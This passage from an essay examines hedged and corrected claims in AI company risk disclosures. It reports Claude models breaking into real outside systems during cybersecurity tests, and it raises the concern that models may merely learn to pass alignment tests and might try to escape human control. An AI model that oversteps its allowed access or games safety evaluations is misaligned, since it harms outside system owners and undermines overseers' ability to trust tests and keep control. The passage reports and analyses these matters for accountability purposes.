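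Haste alone explains at least one omission. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted to disclose quickly, so it used an AI-assisted search to scan about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident.

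Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Preparing to share material with an outside reader therefore led the company to a more complete record. Tetlock and colleagues found a similar result for people who had not yet committed to a position when they learned they would be questioned, but Anthropic had already published its first answer when it made the correction.

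Immature tests are probably the most common reason for vague claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also find no stable scientific consensus, and report that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Under these conditions, "somewhat unlikely" may be the most precise answer an engineer can give.

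Immature tests can explain much of the hedging in the August risk report's published claims, but not the sentence about a factor of two. Anthropic expressed more doubt there in private than in public, whereas immature tests should make both versions of a report equally vague.

Anthropic's letter to Congress raises the same difficulty. According to Calvin's list, the letter said the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and Anthropic later walked this back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The people who wrote it may have been trying to protect Anthropic, or they may have believed the explanation before anyone had finished examining the transcripts. If they already had doubts when they sent it, those doubts should appear in the drafts.
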